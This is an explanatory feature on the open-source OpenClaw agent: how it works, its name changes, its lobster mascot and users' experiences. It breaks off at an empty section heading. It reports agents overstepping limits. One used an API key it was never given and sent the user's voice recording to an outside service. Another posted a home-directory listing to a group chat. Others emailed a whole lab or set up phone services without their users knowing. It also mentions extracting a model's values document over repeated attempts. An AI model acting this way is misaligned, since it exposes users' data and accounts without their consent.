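# Why OpenClaw went viral in early 2026: the lobster meme, the growth of the community and users' experiences

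## What is OpenClaw, and what happened to it in early 2026?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets people give tasks to an AI system by messaging it in a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send email. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, under another name, as a small tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages. Over the next ten weeks he turned it into a general assistant and renamed it several times, and it drew far more attention than a hobby project normally gets. In mid-February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

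OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a user's goal. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot install a program or save a file by itself. Most of OpenClaw is code that turns the model's text into actions and turns the results back into text the model can use.

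### One request, from message to result

The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard tried the software for the Scientific American article *OpenClaw*, forwarding some voice memos to an OpenClaw assistant called Cy to transcribe. Cy downloaded and installed transcription software, ran it on the recordings and saved the text in a document on Béchard's desktop. Béchard doesn't mention telling Cy which software to use or where to find it.

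The forwarded memos went first to the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs one gateway, a long-running program that holds the connections to all the chat services (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat page). If the gateway stops, OpenClaw can't receive messages from them. Many users therefore install OpenClaw on a machine they can leave on day and night, often a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer. A laptop or a rented server also works.

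The gateway then starts a run of the agent, passing the request and some standing instructions to a language model. OpenClaw has no model of its own, though early coverage did not always make this clear. Béchard had picked Claude during setup but could have picked one of OpenAI's models. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Grok and models that run entirely on the user's computer among the other choices.

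OpenClaw also offers the model tools, which are actions the model can request, such as running a command in the computer's terminal. OpenClaw runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The voice memos took several rounds of this, since finding a program, installing it, running it and saving the result are separate steps. Error messages come back the same way, so the model can try another approach if an installation fails. Terminal commands and a web browser cover much of what people do at a desk. Users who connect a phone can also give the agent access to the phone's camera, location and screen recordings.

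When the model has no more actions to request, it writes a final message, which the gateway posts in the chat where the request began. The user sees a question and an answer, as with any chatbot, but also has a new document on the desktop.

### Files, skills and the heartbeat

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw makes up for this with a folder of text files that the agent reads at the start of each session. NVIDIA's guide *Workspace Files* has the fullest list. MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, distilled from a separate folder of daily notes. USER.md holds facts about the user and the user's preferences, IDENTITY.md holds the agent's name and emoji, and AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. If an OpenClaw agent "remembers" that its user hates morning meetings, one of these files probably contains a line to that effect, which the user can delete in any text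 editor.

SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, according to OpenClaw's workspace guide. New users choose a personality during setup. The program prompted Béchard for a name, a personality and a "vibe", and Béchard chose "sharp and efficient" as the vibe. Unlike a chatbot, an OpenClaw agent has its own workspace and memory and keeps running even when nobody is talking to it, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University.

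A skill is a folder of instructions that tells the agent how to do one kind of task. Béchard's agent had to find transcription software for itself, but a transcription skill could have named a suitable program and given the commands for running it. Users share skills on a site called ClawHub, where Weidener and colleagues counted at least 5,705 in early February 2026. A skill is mostly ordinary prose, so people can write one without knowing much about programming.

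Everything described so far starts with a message from the user, but the heartbeat lets OpenClaw start without one. At a set interval, every 30 minutes by default in the current OpenClaw documentation, the software sends the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read and follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and to answer "HEARTBEAT_OK" if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that answer, so the user never sees it. It treats any other answer as an alert and sends it as a chat message if the user has chosen somewhere for alerts to go. The developers' sample checklist has the agent look for urgent messages in the user's inboxes and, in the daytime, check in briefly if nothing else is pending. An agent that starts work or sends messages without a fresh instruction is usually called "proactive", and much of OpenClaw's proactive behaviour comes from this timer.

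Heartbeats cost money because each is a full run of the agent, and companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The developers estimate that a heartbeat with the whole conversation attached can use about 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is nearly five million tokens, not counting the user's own requests. A setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces each heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

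When Steinberger announced the final name on the OpenClaw site, he used the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The gateway and the memory files do sit on hardware that the user controls, but the model usually does not. Someone who picks Claude sends Anthropic the text of each request, along with whatever the agent has read from its files, and pays Anthropic for the processing. Using a model on the user's own computer avoids both, but requires a computer that can run it.

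### Stars, forks, pull requests and downloads

Much of the evidence about OpenClaw's rise comes from GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use. GitHub is a website where they store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which contains its files and a dated record of every change. The other service, npm, is a public registry of packages for JavaScript and the closely related TypeScript, in which most of OpenClaw is written. OpenClaw's README, the repository's introductory page, points new users to npm or one of two similar installers.

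A star is a GitHub user's public bookmark of a project. Giving one takes a single click and does not require installing anything, so it shows interest but does not prove use. A fork is a user's own copy of the whole repository. People usually make one because they intend to change the code, though many never do. To propose a change to the official version, a user opens a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. On 30 January 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 117,532 stars and 16,578 forks for OpenClaw, or about seven stars per fork.

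npm counts a download each time a person or an automated system fetches a package from its registry. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users because they can be too high or too low. One person who installs OpenClaw on two machines and updates it every few days adds a download with each install and update, and a test server that reinstalls the package whenever someone edits the code can add hundreds. People who copy the code directly from GitHub are not counted at all.

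### Steinberger and the changing names

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria, studied software engineering in Vienna and founded PSPDFKit, whose software lets other companies' apps display and edit PDFs. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that running the company for 13 years left him burnt out and unable to write code. Roytburg dates its sale to 2023, but Steinberger wrote in a 2025 blog post, *A New Beginning*, that he had sold it to the investment firm Insight Partners three years earlier. His own account seems safer, and it would make the break that followed about three years long.

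He came back because of AI. In April 2025, according to Roytburg, he tried to build a Twitter analysis tool and discovered that language models could now do the repetitive parts of programming for him. Steinberger built OpenClaw that November with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called it a weekend project. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "was annoyed that it didn't exist, so I just prompted it into existence."

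All the names refer to the same code in the same repository, but they are easy to confuse, and some accounts leave out the first two. The best evidence is the repository's history, from which Willison (2026), a programmer preparing a conference talk, extracted every version of the README's first line with the time of each change. The project's own history page is less reliable for names because someone has replaced older ones with the current one in several places. For example, its account of the 27 January vote that produced the name Moltbot now reads "OpenClaw won, because molting is what lobsters do to grow."

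| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the code as Warelay |
| 3 December 2025 | Warelay becomes CLAWDIS |
| 4 January 2026 (2 January in some accounts) | CLAWDIS becomes Clawdbot |
| 27 January 2026 | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot |
| 28 January 2026 | Matt Schlicht launches Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents |
| 30 January 2026 | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
| 14 February 2026 (15 February in some reports) | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI |

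The name in the README changed to Clawdbot on 4 January, and OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists "rename completion" under release 2026.1.4. The word "completion" suggests that the work had begun earlier, which may explain the date of 2 January. The February dates differ because Steinberger published his announcement on his own website on Saturday the 14th, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted about it on X on Sunday. Mijares Torres (2026) reported Altman's post that evening in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

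The first lines that Willison collected also show a change of purpose. On 24 November Steinberger described Warelay as a "WhatsApp Relay CLI", a program operated by typing commands. By 3 December it was a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and five days later he added Telegram. On 19 December, about a month before most people heard of the software, he changed the description to "Personal AI Assistant". The name was still CLAWDIS then, and the new description stayed through all three renamings in January.

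Clawd, as distinct from Clawdbot, was Steinberger's own running assistant and also the project's lobster character. OpenClaw's history page dates Clawd's start to 25 November 2025. Clawd became Molty on 27 January, when Steinberger changed the project's name from Clawdbot to Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic. Moltbook is a separate project that Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, built for agents like those that OpenClaw runs. Lichtenberg (2026) dates its launch to Wednesday 28 January, the day after the change to Moltbot.

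Steinberger moved to OpenAI without handing the software over to the company. He wrote that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation and "stay open and independent", and Altman promised that OpenAI would keep supporting it. Steinberger said he took the job because he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use. He thought this would need a much broader change, more work on safety, and access to the newest models.

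## What was new about using it?

In *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger told Fridman that he had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025. Early on he loaded his WhatsApp messages into one of OpenAI's models and asked it questions such as "What makes this friendship meaningful?" Some of the answers left his friends teary-eyed. He dropped the idea because he assumed the big AI companies would build such an assistant. In November he still couldn't find one, so he made a prototype in about an hour.

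The prototype only connected WhatsApp to Claude Code. When a message arrived, it launched Claude Code with the message as the instruction and posted the reply in the chat. Launching Claude Code every time made it slow, but the agent could use all the small command-line tools Steinberger had built over the previous months. He often puts screenshots in his prompts, so he spent a few more hours adding support for images.

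### The voice message in Marrakesh

Steinberger then went to Marrakesh on a birthday trip with friends. The internet connection was shaky but WhatsApp still worked, and he used the prototype to translate things and find places to go. He once sent it a question about a restaurant as a voice message. He had only written code to handle text and images, but the typing indicator appeared and the prototype answered his question.

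Steinberger asked the agent how it had done this, and repeated its explanation to Fridman and in his notes for a talk. According to the agent, the recording had arrived as a file with no extension, because the WhatsApp library he used passed on files of any kind. The agent read the file's header, the opening bytes that identify a format, and found Opus audio (unrelated to Anthropic's Claude Opus models). It used the program ffmpeg to convert the recording to WAV, a more widely accepted format, then looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, but Steinberger had not installed it. The agent then found an OpenAI key, the password-like code that gives a program access to the company's services, in his computer's settings. It sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription using curl, a standard tool for transferring data over the internet. When the text came back, it answered as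 if he had typed the question.

Steinberger's two accounts differ a little. He told Fridman that he was in a hurry and sent the voice message without thinking, but in one passage of his notes he wondered what would happen if he tried. The list of steps comes from the agent, and language models can be wrong about how they did something. But each step is an ordinary command, and the agent could hardly have answered the question without a transcript.

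Steinberger was especially impressed that the agent used the online service, since installing Whisper would have meant downloading a large model while he waited. He thinks models trained to be good at programming become good at solving problems in general. But without asking him, the agent also used a key he had not given it for this purpose and sent a recording of his voice to another company.

### A familiar chat app and a whole computer

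Federico Viticci, the founder of the Apple news site MacStories, immediately liked using the agent through a chat app. He wrote in *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026) that he could use an app he already knew, and that messaging the agent in Telegram made it feel more like an actual assistant. Béchard of Scientific American had his agent send audio updates about a coding project, listened to them while cooking and replied by voice. Steinberger worked on making the agent behave naturally in a chat. A language model always produces some reply, which is annoying in a group conversation, so he gave the agent a special "no reply" answer that lets it stay silent.

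Chat has disadvantages for serious programming. The blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* says that Telegram shows less of what the agent is doing, and gives the user less control, than a development environment does. Steinberger largely agrees, and told Fridman that when he programs for hours he wants a big screen, "not WhatsApp".

The agent on the other end of the chat could use the whole computer. Steinberger describes his agent checking him in for a flight by finding his passport on Dropbox and working through the British Airways website. Béchard told his agent to set up whatever software it needed to make phone calls and to call him when it was ready. It later called and introduced itself as Cy in a slightly robotic voice.

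Viticci used the same access for a more routine and perhaps more useful task. He had been paying Zapier, a service that links apps, to create a new project in his to-do list after each issue of his newsletter. After five minutes of back and forth, OpenClaw had set up a scheduled job on his Mac mini that did the same thing without a subscription. He wrote in MacStories that ChatGPT and Claude offer only the features their developers have given them. OpenClaw could often build a missing feature using a terminal and an internet connection.

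### Memory and personality

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who already used Claude Code, had to keep reminding it of things from earlier sessions. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, he listed persistent memory as one of three differences that appealed to him, along with the chat apps and OpenClaw running on his own machine. OpenClaw keeps this memory in notes, which can also record how to do things. When agents at Bau Lab set up their own email, they wrote down the whole procedure so they could repeat it after a restart.

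In practice, the memory was unreliable. According to *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), early versions broke down when the conversation grew too long, and users had to explain their background again every few days. The developers reworked the memory system for version 2.0, released on 31 August 2026, long after the software had become famous.

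The prototype had Claude Code's friendly, flattering manner, which sounded wrong to Steinberger because friends don't write like that on WhatsApp, so he added a personality. The idea for SOUL.md came from a document in which Anthropic set out the values it wanted Claude to have. Before Anthropic published it, people had extracted an approximate copy from the model over hundreds of attempts. Steinberger showed this text to his agent, discussed it with the agent on WhatsApp and let it write its own soul file. One line, addressed to later sessions with no memory of writing it, reads "If you're reading this in a future session, hello." Steinberger told Fridman that this was still only matrix calculations but gave him goosebumps.

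Until late December, other people who installed the software got a very dry agent. Steinberger had kept his own files private, and the templates that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote for new users were dull. He asked his agent to rewrite them to reflect its own personality, and new agents became livelier. An agent's personality also depended on the model. Steinberger considered Claude Opus extremely good at staying in character but compared Codex to dry bread.

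### Messages nobody asked for

The heartbeat began as the prompt "surprise me", which Steinberger sent automatically every half hour. He later made the wording more specific. By 7 January the default prompt, recorded in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), included an instruction to "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. So when an agent unexpectedly asked "How's your day?", it was following an instruction that most users had probably never seen.

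Steinberger gives the example of a message his agent sent him in hospital after a shoulder operation, asking whether he was okay. The agent usually did nothing at a heartbeat. But a heartbeat runs inside the user's main conversation, so the model received the prompt to check up on him along with earlier messages that mentioned the operation. He found that messages like this made the agent "a lot more relatable", but also called them a little creepy.

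Other users woke up to finished work. Invezz's *All about OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Goutham Jay installed OpenClaw on an old Mac mini before going to bed, gave it access to his analytics tools and asked it to help raise his one-person business to $20,000 a month in recurring revenue. By morning the agent had created a team of other agents, which had opened pull requests for him to review. Jay called it "real sci-fi", though the agent was pursuing a very broad goal he had set, with the details left open. At Bau Lab, agents repaired a crashed email connection at 3 AM without being asked, and another agent emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

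*Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a user whose agent woke him with a phone call. He said the agent had registered a phone number and connected itself to a voice service without his knowledge, then waited until morning to call. Béchard's call from Cy sounds similar, but Béchard had requested it.

Many messages that seemed spontaneous were scheduled. Viticci's illustrated morning report, for example, came from a job he had asked OpenClaw to run daily. A heartbeat leaves more to the model, but the resulting messages can feel much the same as scheduled ones because both arrive before the user has typed anything.

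### An agent that could change its own code

For a long time, users could only install OpenClaw by downloading its source code and building the program from it, so they all had the code on disk, where the agent could edit it. Steinberger also told the agent where to find its source code and documentation and which model it was running on. Users who disliked something could ask the agent to change it. When something broke, Steinberger himself asked the agent which tools it could see and what error it was getting, then had it read its own source code to find the cause. He told Fridman that he hadn't really planned self-modifying software, and that "it just happened". Some people who had never programmed later submitted their changes to the project.

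Most of the changes that users described were smaller. Viticci sent his agent a link to an article he had written about transcribing audio, and within two minutes it had turned the method into a skill. When he asked for spoken replies, it read the documentation of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, asked him for a login and made three test voices for him to choose from. Both changes extended what the agent could do without rewriting OpenClaw itself or altering the language model. As Viticci wrote in MacStories, the agent becomes smarter for a particular user, "but not more intelligent in general".

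OpenClaw agents can edit their own settings, and *A Week with OpenClaw* (2026) reports that they broke their configurations, hallucinated and needed constant babysitting. It found no use that justified the trouble and suggests that the real value lay in the learning. Viticci was delighted with the software, but he also wrote that he had learned more about several technical subjects in a week than in almost two decades of tinkering. For users like these, much of the fun was in adjusting the agent, whether or not it saved them any time.

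### Was any of it new?

Many programmers saw nothing in this that they didn't already have. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that developers had for years been building memory that lasts between sessions, that scheduled jobs are decades old, that plug-ins are a standard pattern, and that WhatsApp and Telegram have well-documented ways for programs to connect. *Who is OpenClaw for?* concludes that the software adds little for engineers who already use Claude Code.

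Steinberger accepts most of this. When Fridman teased him that the heartbeat was only a cron job, the standard Unix way of running a command on a schedule, he agreed. But he said that rearranging existing things and adding a few new ideas can be all the magic a product needs. His example was Dropbox, which one could dismiss as FTP, a much older way of transferring files, "with extra steps".

The critics are right that OpenClaw's parts were not new. In the Marrakesh story, Claude Code handled the voice message, and anyone who had given it the same file and access could have seen something similar. But the critics were mostly describing what the software could do, while many users were excited about what it was like to use. Refactoring's *my experience with openclaw* picks out memory, scheduled work and chat as the features that set OpenClaw apart, and attributes their appeal to user experience.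 Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, also says automation is not new, but sees something new in a single system covering so many tasks that people used to automate separately.

Many of OpenClaw's early enthusiasts could probably have assembled something similar themselves, using tools such as cron jobs, but hadn't. The blogger Gruber (2026) observed on 26 January that "all the excitement is being registered by people who already understand it". One exception was a non-technical friend of Steinberger's, who loved it, built small tools with it and within days upgraded to a subscription costing about 200 euros a month, though Steinberger had installed it for him and paid for the first subscription.

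The Dropbox comparison shows that a product made from existing parts can succeed, but many such products have failed. Comparing OpenClaw with earlier agents is a better test of what was new about using it.

### Auto-GPT, the agents of 2025 and better models

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, was also meant to pursue a goal by itself, and its GitHub stars rose in much the same way. Its agents got stuck in loops, hallucinated and ran up large bills, according to O'Reilly, and people soon gave up on it. O'Reilly attributes the difference to newer models, which could use several tools in a row and recover from errors. The models it names, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are slightly too recent to explain the excitement in January. Viticci was using Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released at about the time Steinberger built the prototype.

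Reliability matters so much because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a six-step task about 26% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish about 89% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but handling the voice message took roughly six steps, and the agent had to change its plan when Whisper was missing.

Steinberger had seen the improvement in his own work. Earlier in 2025 he built VibeTunnel, which let him control his computer's terminal from a web browser. He tried to have AI models rewrite a core part of it in another programming language, but every attempt failed. Some months later he gave Codex the same job in a two-sentence prompt. It ran for over five hours and produced a working version with one detail for him to fix. In his talk notes, Steinberger writes that he could more or less trust agents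 to get things right on the first try from about late October 2025, which was only a few weeks before the prototype.

Better models can't be the whole explanation, though, because the big companies had them too. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) recalls that Google, Apple, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all trying to build agents, and that he correctly predicted agents would not take off in 2025. He had argued that an assistant for booking travel or managing a calendar would not work if it had to serve those companies' existing business models.

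Steinberger pointed to more practical obstacles. He told Fridman that a company must get certified by Google before its product can read customers' Gmail, which can take half a year, and that startups sometimes buy other startups just to avoid the process. An OpenClaw user can connect their own account with their own key. Websites also tend to block internet addresses that belong to data centres, where a company would normally run its agents, while an agent on a Mac mini at home has an ordinary household address.

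OpenClaw also started with very broad permissions. Steinberger compared it to running a coding agent with the permission checks switched off, and said every engineer he knew who worked with agents did this. A programmer who understands the risk can reasonably choose to do so, but a large company would find it much harder to offer this to the public. When newcomers to the project's Discord server asked Steinberger what a terminal was, he told them not to use OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway.

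## Where did the space lobster come from, and what did it do for the project?

OpenClaw's lobster mascot began as a pun and was nearly as old as the software. The Discord server where Steinberger told newcomers to wait before using OpenClaw had a rule against mentioning butter. He told Fridman the rule was there "for obvious reasons", since people eat lobster with butter.

### A pun, a lobster and a time machine

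Steinberger's first prototype ran on Claude, and his agent was called Clawd. When he announced the final name on the OpenClaw site, he described Clawd as "a playful pun on 'Claude' with a claw". Claude Code already had a small pixel mascot called Clawd, which Stark Insider (2025) wrote about in October 2025, a month before Steinberger's Clawd existed. The writer didn't know where Anthropic had got the name, and found only a fictional character called Clawd Wolf and news stories about a rare orange lobster called Jean-Clawd.

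Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* traces the name to this mascot, "the monster users see while reloading Claude Code". Claude Code had been Steinberger's main coding tool earlier in 2025, so he had probably seen the mascot. But he told Fridman that when he gave the agent a personality, he also told it to name itself. He then started to explain the lobster but lost track of what he was saying. Both accounts could be true, but they don't establish whether Steinberger or the model came up with "Clawd".

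The space theme came from *Doctor Who*, the British television series about a time traveller whose ship is called the TARDIS. Steinberger, a fan, imagined Clawd as a lobster in a TARDIS. The lobster stood for the agent and the TARDIS for the harness, the code around the model that lets it act. He felt he couldn't call the software TARDIS, so on 3 December he renamed it CLAWDIS, from "claw" and "TARDIS".

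He added a page of backstory the same day. According to OpenClaw's *The Lore of CLAWDIS* (2025), the software was "bigger on the inside (130k tokens!)", which probably refers to how much text the agent could take in at once. The software also occasionally made strange noises and was "definitely not stolen from Gallifrey", the planet where the Doctor stole the TARDIS.

The lobster's catchphrase has the same origin. The lobsters on the lore page shout "EXFOLIATE!", which "promotes good skincare", in a play on the "EXTERMINATE!" of the Daleks, the best-known villains in *Doctor Who*. Steinberger ended his note on that day's code changes with the word. Exfoliating removes dead skin, so the joke still fit with little change in January, when shedding a shell became the project's theme.

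Fridman asked what a space lobster had to do with anything. Steinberger said he just wanted to make it weird, and that there was "no big grand plan".

### A comic history in the documentation

The project's documentation included a lore page with a cast of characters. It describes Clawd as "Possibly too powerful. Definitely too enthusiastic." The entry for Steinberger reads "Gave a lobster shell access. May regret this." A shell is also the program that runs typed commands, so the pun is a fair summary of the security problem. The third character is Mario, a "pen-tester", meaning someone who has permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenClaw's *Credits* gives his full name, Mario Zechner, and lists him between Steinberger, "lobster whisperer", and Clawd, "the space lobster who demanded a better name".

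OpenClaw's first lore page lists three "great incidents", all dated 3 December 2025. In one, the directory dump, Zechner apparently asked Clawd to run `find ~`, which lists every file and folder in the user's home directory, and post the output. Clawd shared the whole list in a group chat. Steinberger asked Clawd what they had discussed about talking with people.

Zechner also claimed that an affair was going on in private messages, but Clawd checked the message logs and answered "Nice try Mario". In the third incident, a joke about giving Clawd legs ended with prices for three robots: $74,500 for Boston Dynamics' Spot, $40,000 for a Unitree G1 EDU and $50,000 for a Figure 02. In a stage direction, Steinberger nervously checks whether the agent can use his credit card.

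The directory dump was a security failure, even if the person asking was a friend. Steinberger joked about it but also took it seriously. The same batch of changes added a security guide with lessons from the incident.

The page's religious language also has a practical side. The "sacred texts" are the agent's ordinary working files, including its soul file, its memory notes and a file about Steinberger called peter.md. In the Lobster's Creed, Clawd promises to "EXFOLIATE my enemies with kindness", but it also makes promises that resemble the rules people give an agent after something has gone wrong. It promises not to dump directories to strangers, not to tweet without permission, and to use heredoc for exclamation marks. A heredoc passes a block of text to a shell, which can otherwise misread an exclamation mark as an instruction.

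The lore page was also a style guide. A note dated 4 January at the top of the file for Clawdbot (2026) describes it as backstory "for context and tone" and recommends it to anyone writing documentation or interface text that mentions the lore. AI models probably did much of this writing, since Steinberger told Fridman that they generated most of the documentation. He didn't think an agent would come up with the jokes shown when the program starts, such as one about building it on caffeine and willpower. He wanted these messages to make people smile and expect something fun that was "not yet Microsoft Exchange 2025".

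### How the lore page changed

The lore page is the project's comic account of its own history. Contributors had begun overwriting old names in it by 9 January, which spoiled the original pun:

| Version of the lore page | How it explains the name |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS = CLAW + TARDIS |
| 9 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT = CLAW + TARDIS |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot = MOLT + BOT |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw = MOLT + BOT |
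| Later | OpenClaw = OPEN + CLAW |

The story in the 9 January version for Clawdbot begins with a sensible program called Clawdbot, then describes the birth of Clawdbot. By the early hours of 30 January, the page for OpenClaw (2026) had new names inside quotations, so Steinberger appeared to have chosen "openclaw" three days before that name existed. He told Fridman that Codex took about ten hours over the final renaming because the job was trickier than a search and replace, but the result on this page looks very much like one.

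The 27 January version for Moltbot still has the old names in its quotations, which makes it the best version for that day's events. It is less reliable about December. Zechner is no longer in it, so the directory dump appears to be Clawd's own unprompted blunder. A Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, has also replaced the Figure 02 in the robot shopping. It is marked "actually ordered!", though the date is still 3 December.

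### Handsome Molty

On 27 January, after Anthropic's trademark request, the lobster needed a new picture as well as a new name. Steinberger gave the agent, now called Molty, extra access and told it, "make yourself a new face". According to the Moltbot lore page, Molty made more than 20 attempts while the community watched "in horror and delight". The attempts included space potato aliens, bartender lobsters in suspenders, baby lobsters that were "too cute" and a logo for STARCLAW SOLUTIONS, a company the AI had invented.

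Someone then asked for a mascot that looked "5 years older", and Molty produced a lobster with a man's face. Within minutes, people turned it into a meme called "Handsome Squidward vs Handsome Molty". Handsome Squidward is a popular old meme from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in which the sour-faced Squidward grows a huge chiselled jaw.

Like the lore page, TechRadar's *Moltbot briefly becomes the internet’s favorite AI chatbot after chaotic rebrand* describes a widely shared image of a lobster with a human face. It reports that Steinberger made the request to age the mascot as a joke, and that many people thought the picture was genuine for a while.

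The image was easy to remix because it was absurd on its own and resembled a joke many people already knew. The lore page credits the Squidward version to "crypto grifters". Speculators were promoting tokens under the project's names that day, and a viral lobster was free advertising for them, so some of its spread came from people with little interest in the software.

### The lobster way

The lobster emoji appears throughout the project's pages. On 26 January, Clawdbot's GitHub page described the software as "Your own personal AI assistant. Any OS. Any Platform. The lobster way", followed by the emoji. The project's smaller repositories had themed names too. Lobster was a tool for chaining tasks together, barnacle was a "useful bot that *sticks* around... heh", and flawd-bot was Clawd's evil twin.

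Community members joined in when they met on Discord on 27 January to choose a new name, with suggestions that included Shelldon, Pinchy, Thermidor and Scuttlebot. The lore page calls the project's wider world "the Moltiverse" and its members "Friends of the Crustacean". Later versions for OpenClaw add "Yee-claw", "Claw abiding citizens", "Clawntroversy" and "The claw is the law", a slogan that a member called ELU put on a western-style banner. The page dates these to 30 January and already calls them "traditions", so they show the team's sense of humour better than they show how members usually talked.

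Other people adopted the lobster, though. Fridman read out a post asking Steinberger to make setup easier so that ordinary people could "have their own lobster", and Chinese users later called running an agent "raising lobsters". Steinberger remembered robots in lobster costumes at ClawCon, a gathering of users in San Francisco. Moltbook's logo was a lobster version of Snoo, Reddit's alien mascot, according to Know Your Meme's *Moltbook*. Agents on the site also produced a lobster religion.

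### Did the lobster make OpenClaw popular?

Fridman asked Steinberger why OpenClaw had won when so many companies were building agents in 2025. "Because they all take themselves too serious," he answered, adding that it is hard to compete with someone who is just there to have fun. Steinberger is a good source on what he was trying to do but a much weaker one on why it worked, because plenty of people build software for fun and those who don't succeed are rarely asked to explain why.

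The lobster probably helped most by making the project recognisable, since it gave people a memorable image for an AI agent, which is otherwise hard to picture. It also stayed the same while the software went through three names in the last week of January. Someone who had heard of Clawdbot could easily have missed that OpenClaw was the same thing. On the day of the last name change, Reece (2026), a developer who had liked the name Moltbot, pointed out that the project could "still lean on the lobster branding". Saleem's *Oh God…The Clawdbot Is Now OpenClaw* pictured the three names as three red robotic characters. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* introduced the software as a "lobster-themed AI personal assistant". None of these writers credits the lobster with bringing them to the project.

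Humour can attract programmers. *With Great Humor Comes Great Developer Engagement* (2023) combines case studies of software projects with a survey of 125 developers, of whom 117 expected to react positively to humour in software development. According to KTH, the Swedish university, the researchers recruited people through forums such as Reddit and Hacker News, so those who enjoy humour in software may have been more likely to answer.

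One case study covers Volkswagen, a joke package named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. It makes a program's tests appear to pass whenever they run on an automated testing server. According to the study, it had more than 12,700 stars and 23 appearances among GitHub's top trending projects, but only 13 contributors. A joke can evidently collect thousands of stars without being useful for its stated purpose. By 30 January, OpenClaw had more than nine times as many stars as this very successful joke.

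A mascot might also make people more forgiving. An agent that posts a private list of files is alarming, but the same story told with "visible lobster embarrassment" is funny. Users who expect a slightly daft lobster may also put up with more crashes than a paying Microsoft customer would. TechRadar suggests something similar when it says that people love "a scrappy project trying to survive its own sudden fame" and a mascot with meme potential. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Jokes about trusting a lobster can also make a serious risk look harmless.

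The evidence on memes is weaker than the stories suggest. Saleem mentions "thousands of memes" without saying how many featured a lobster. Know Your Meme gives figures for popular posts about Moltbook, but their jokes are mostly about AI agents. Two examples would work equally well without a lobster. A joke about a programmer who tells a language model to pretend to be alive, and is then horrified when it says it is, got over 61,000 likes in two days. A screenshot of an agent complaining that its human wanted a shorter summary got over 31,000.

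The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that the mascot caused the growth. Clawd dates from late November, and by 3 December the project had the space lobster, the creed and the catchphrase. On 26 January, Clawdbot had 31,795 stars on GitHub, and four days later it had more than three and a half times as many. The mascot had barely changed in nearly two months, so it can't by itself explain why so many people arrived in those four days, although it may have helped to hold their attention.

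Two comparisons suggest that visitors came for the assistant rather than the lobster. Auto-GPT's stars rose in much the same way in 2023 without a lobster. The project's purest joke, flawd-bot, had nine stars on 26 January, though that comparison isn't fair because nobody was promoting it.

The Stark Insider writer, who already used Claude Code, found that its pixel mascot "completely shifted" how working in the terminal felt, and compared it to a lava lamp in a server room. A mascot can make a program more pleasant to use without being the reason people chose it. TechRadar concludes that "the lobster mascot is optional" and explains OpenClaw's appeal mainly by its promise to organise people's digital lives through apps they already use.

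Steinberger's answer is more convincing if it applies to the product as well as the mascot. A company that took itself seriously would probably not have released an agent with broad access to a user's computer, or started its proactive feature with the prompt "surprise me". The attitude behind the lobster also led to some of the features that people liked and many of the risks.

The programmer Felix Krause encountered the lobster character and the software's practical uses at the same time. On 13 December, weeks before the surge, Steinberger added him to a WhatsApp group with Clawd. When they discussed setting up a bot for Krause too, Clawd replied "LOBSTER BRO!" and imagined the two agents asking each other when Steinberger had last slept. Krause installed the software six days later. His account of using it covers travel plans, home heating and searching old messages, and barely mentions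 lobsters. It is still hard to say whether the character or the features won him over, because one of Clawd's most excitable messages in that chat was largely a list of new features.

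## How did word of it spread?

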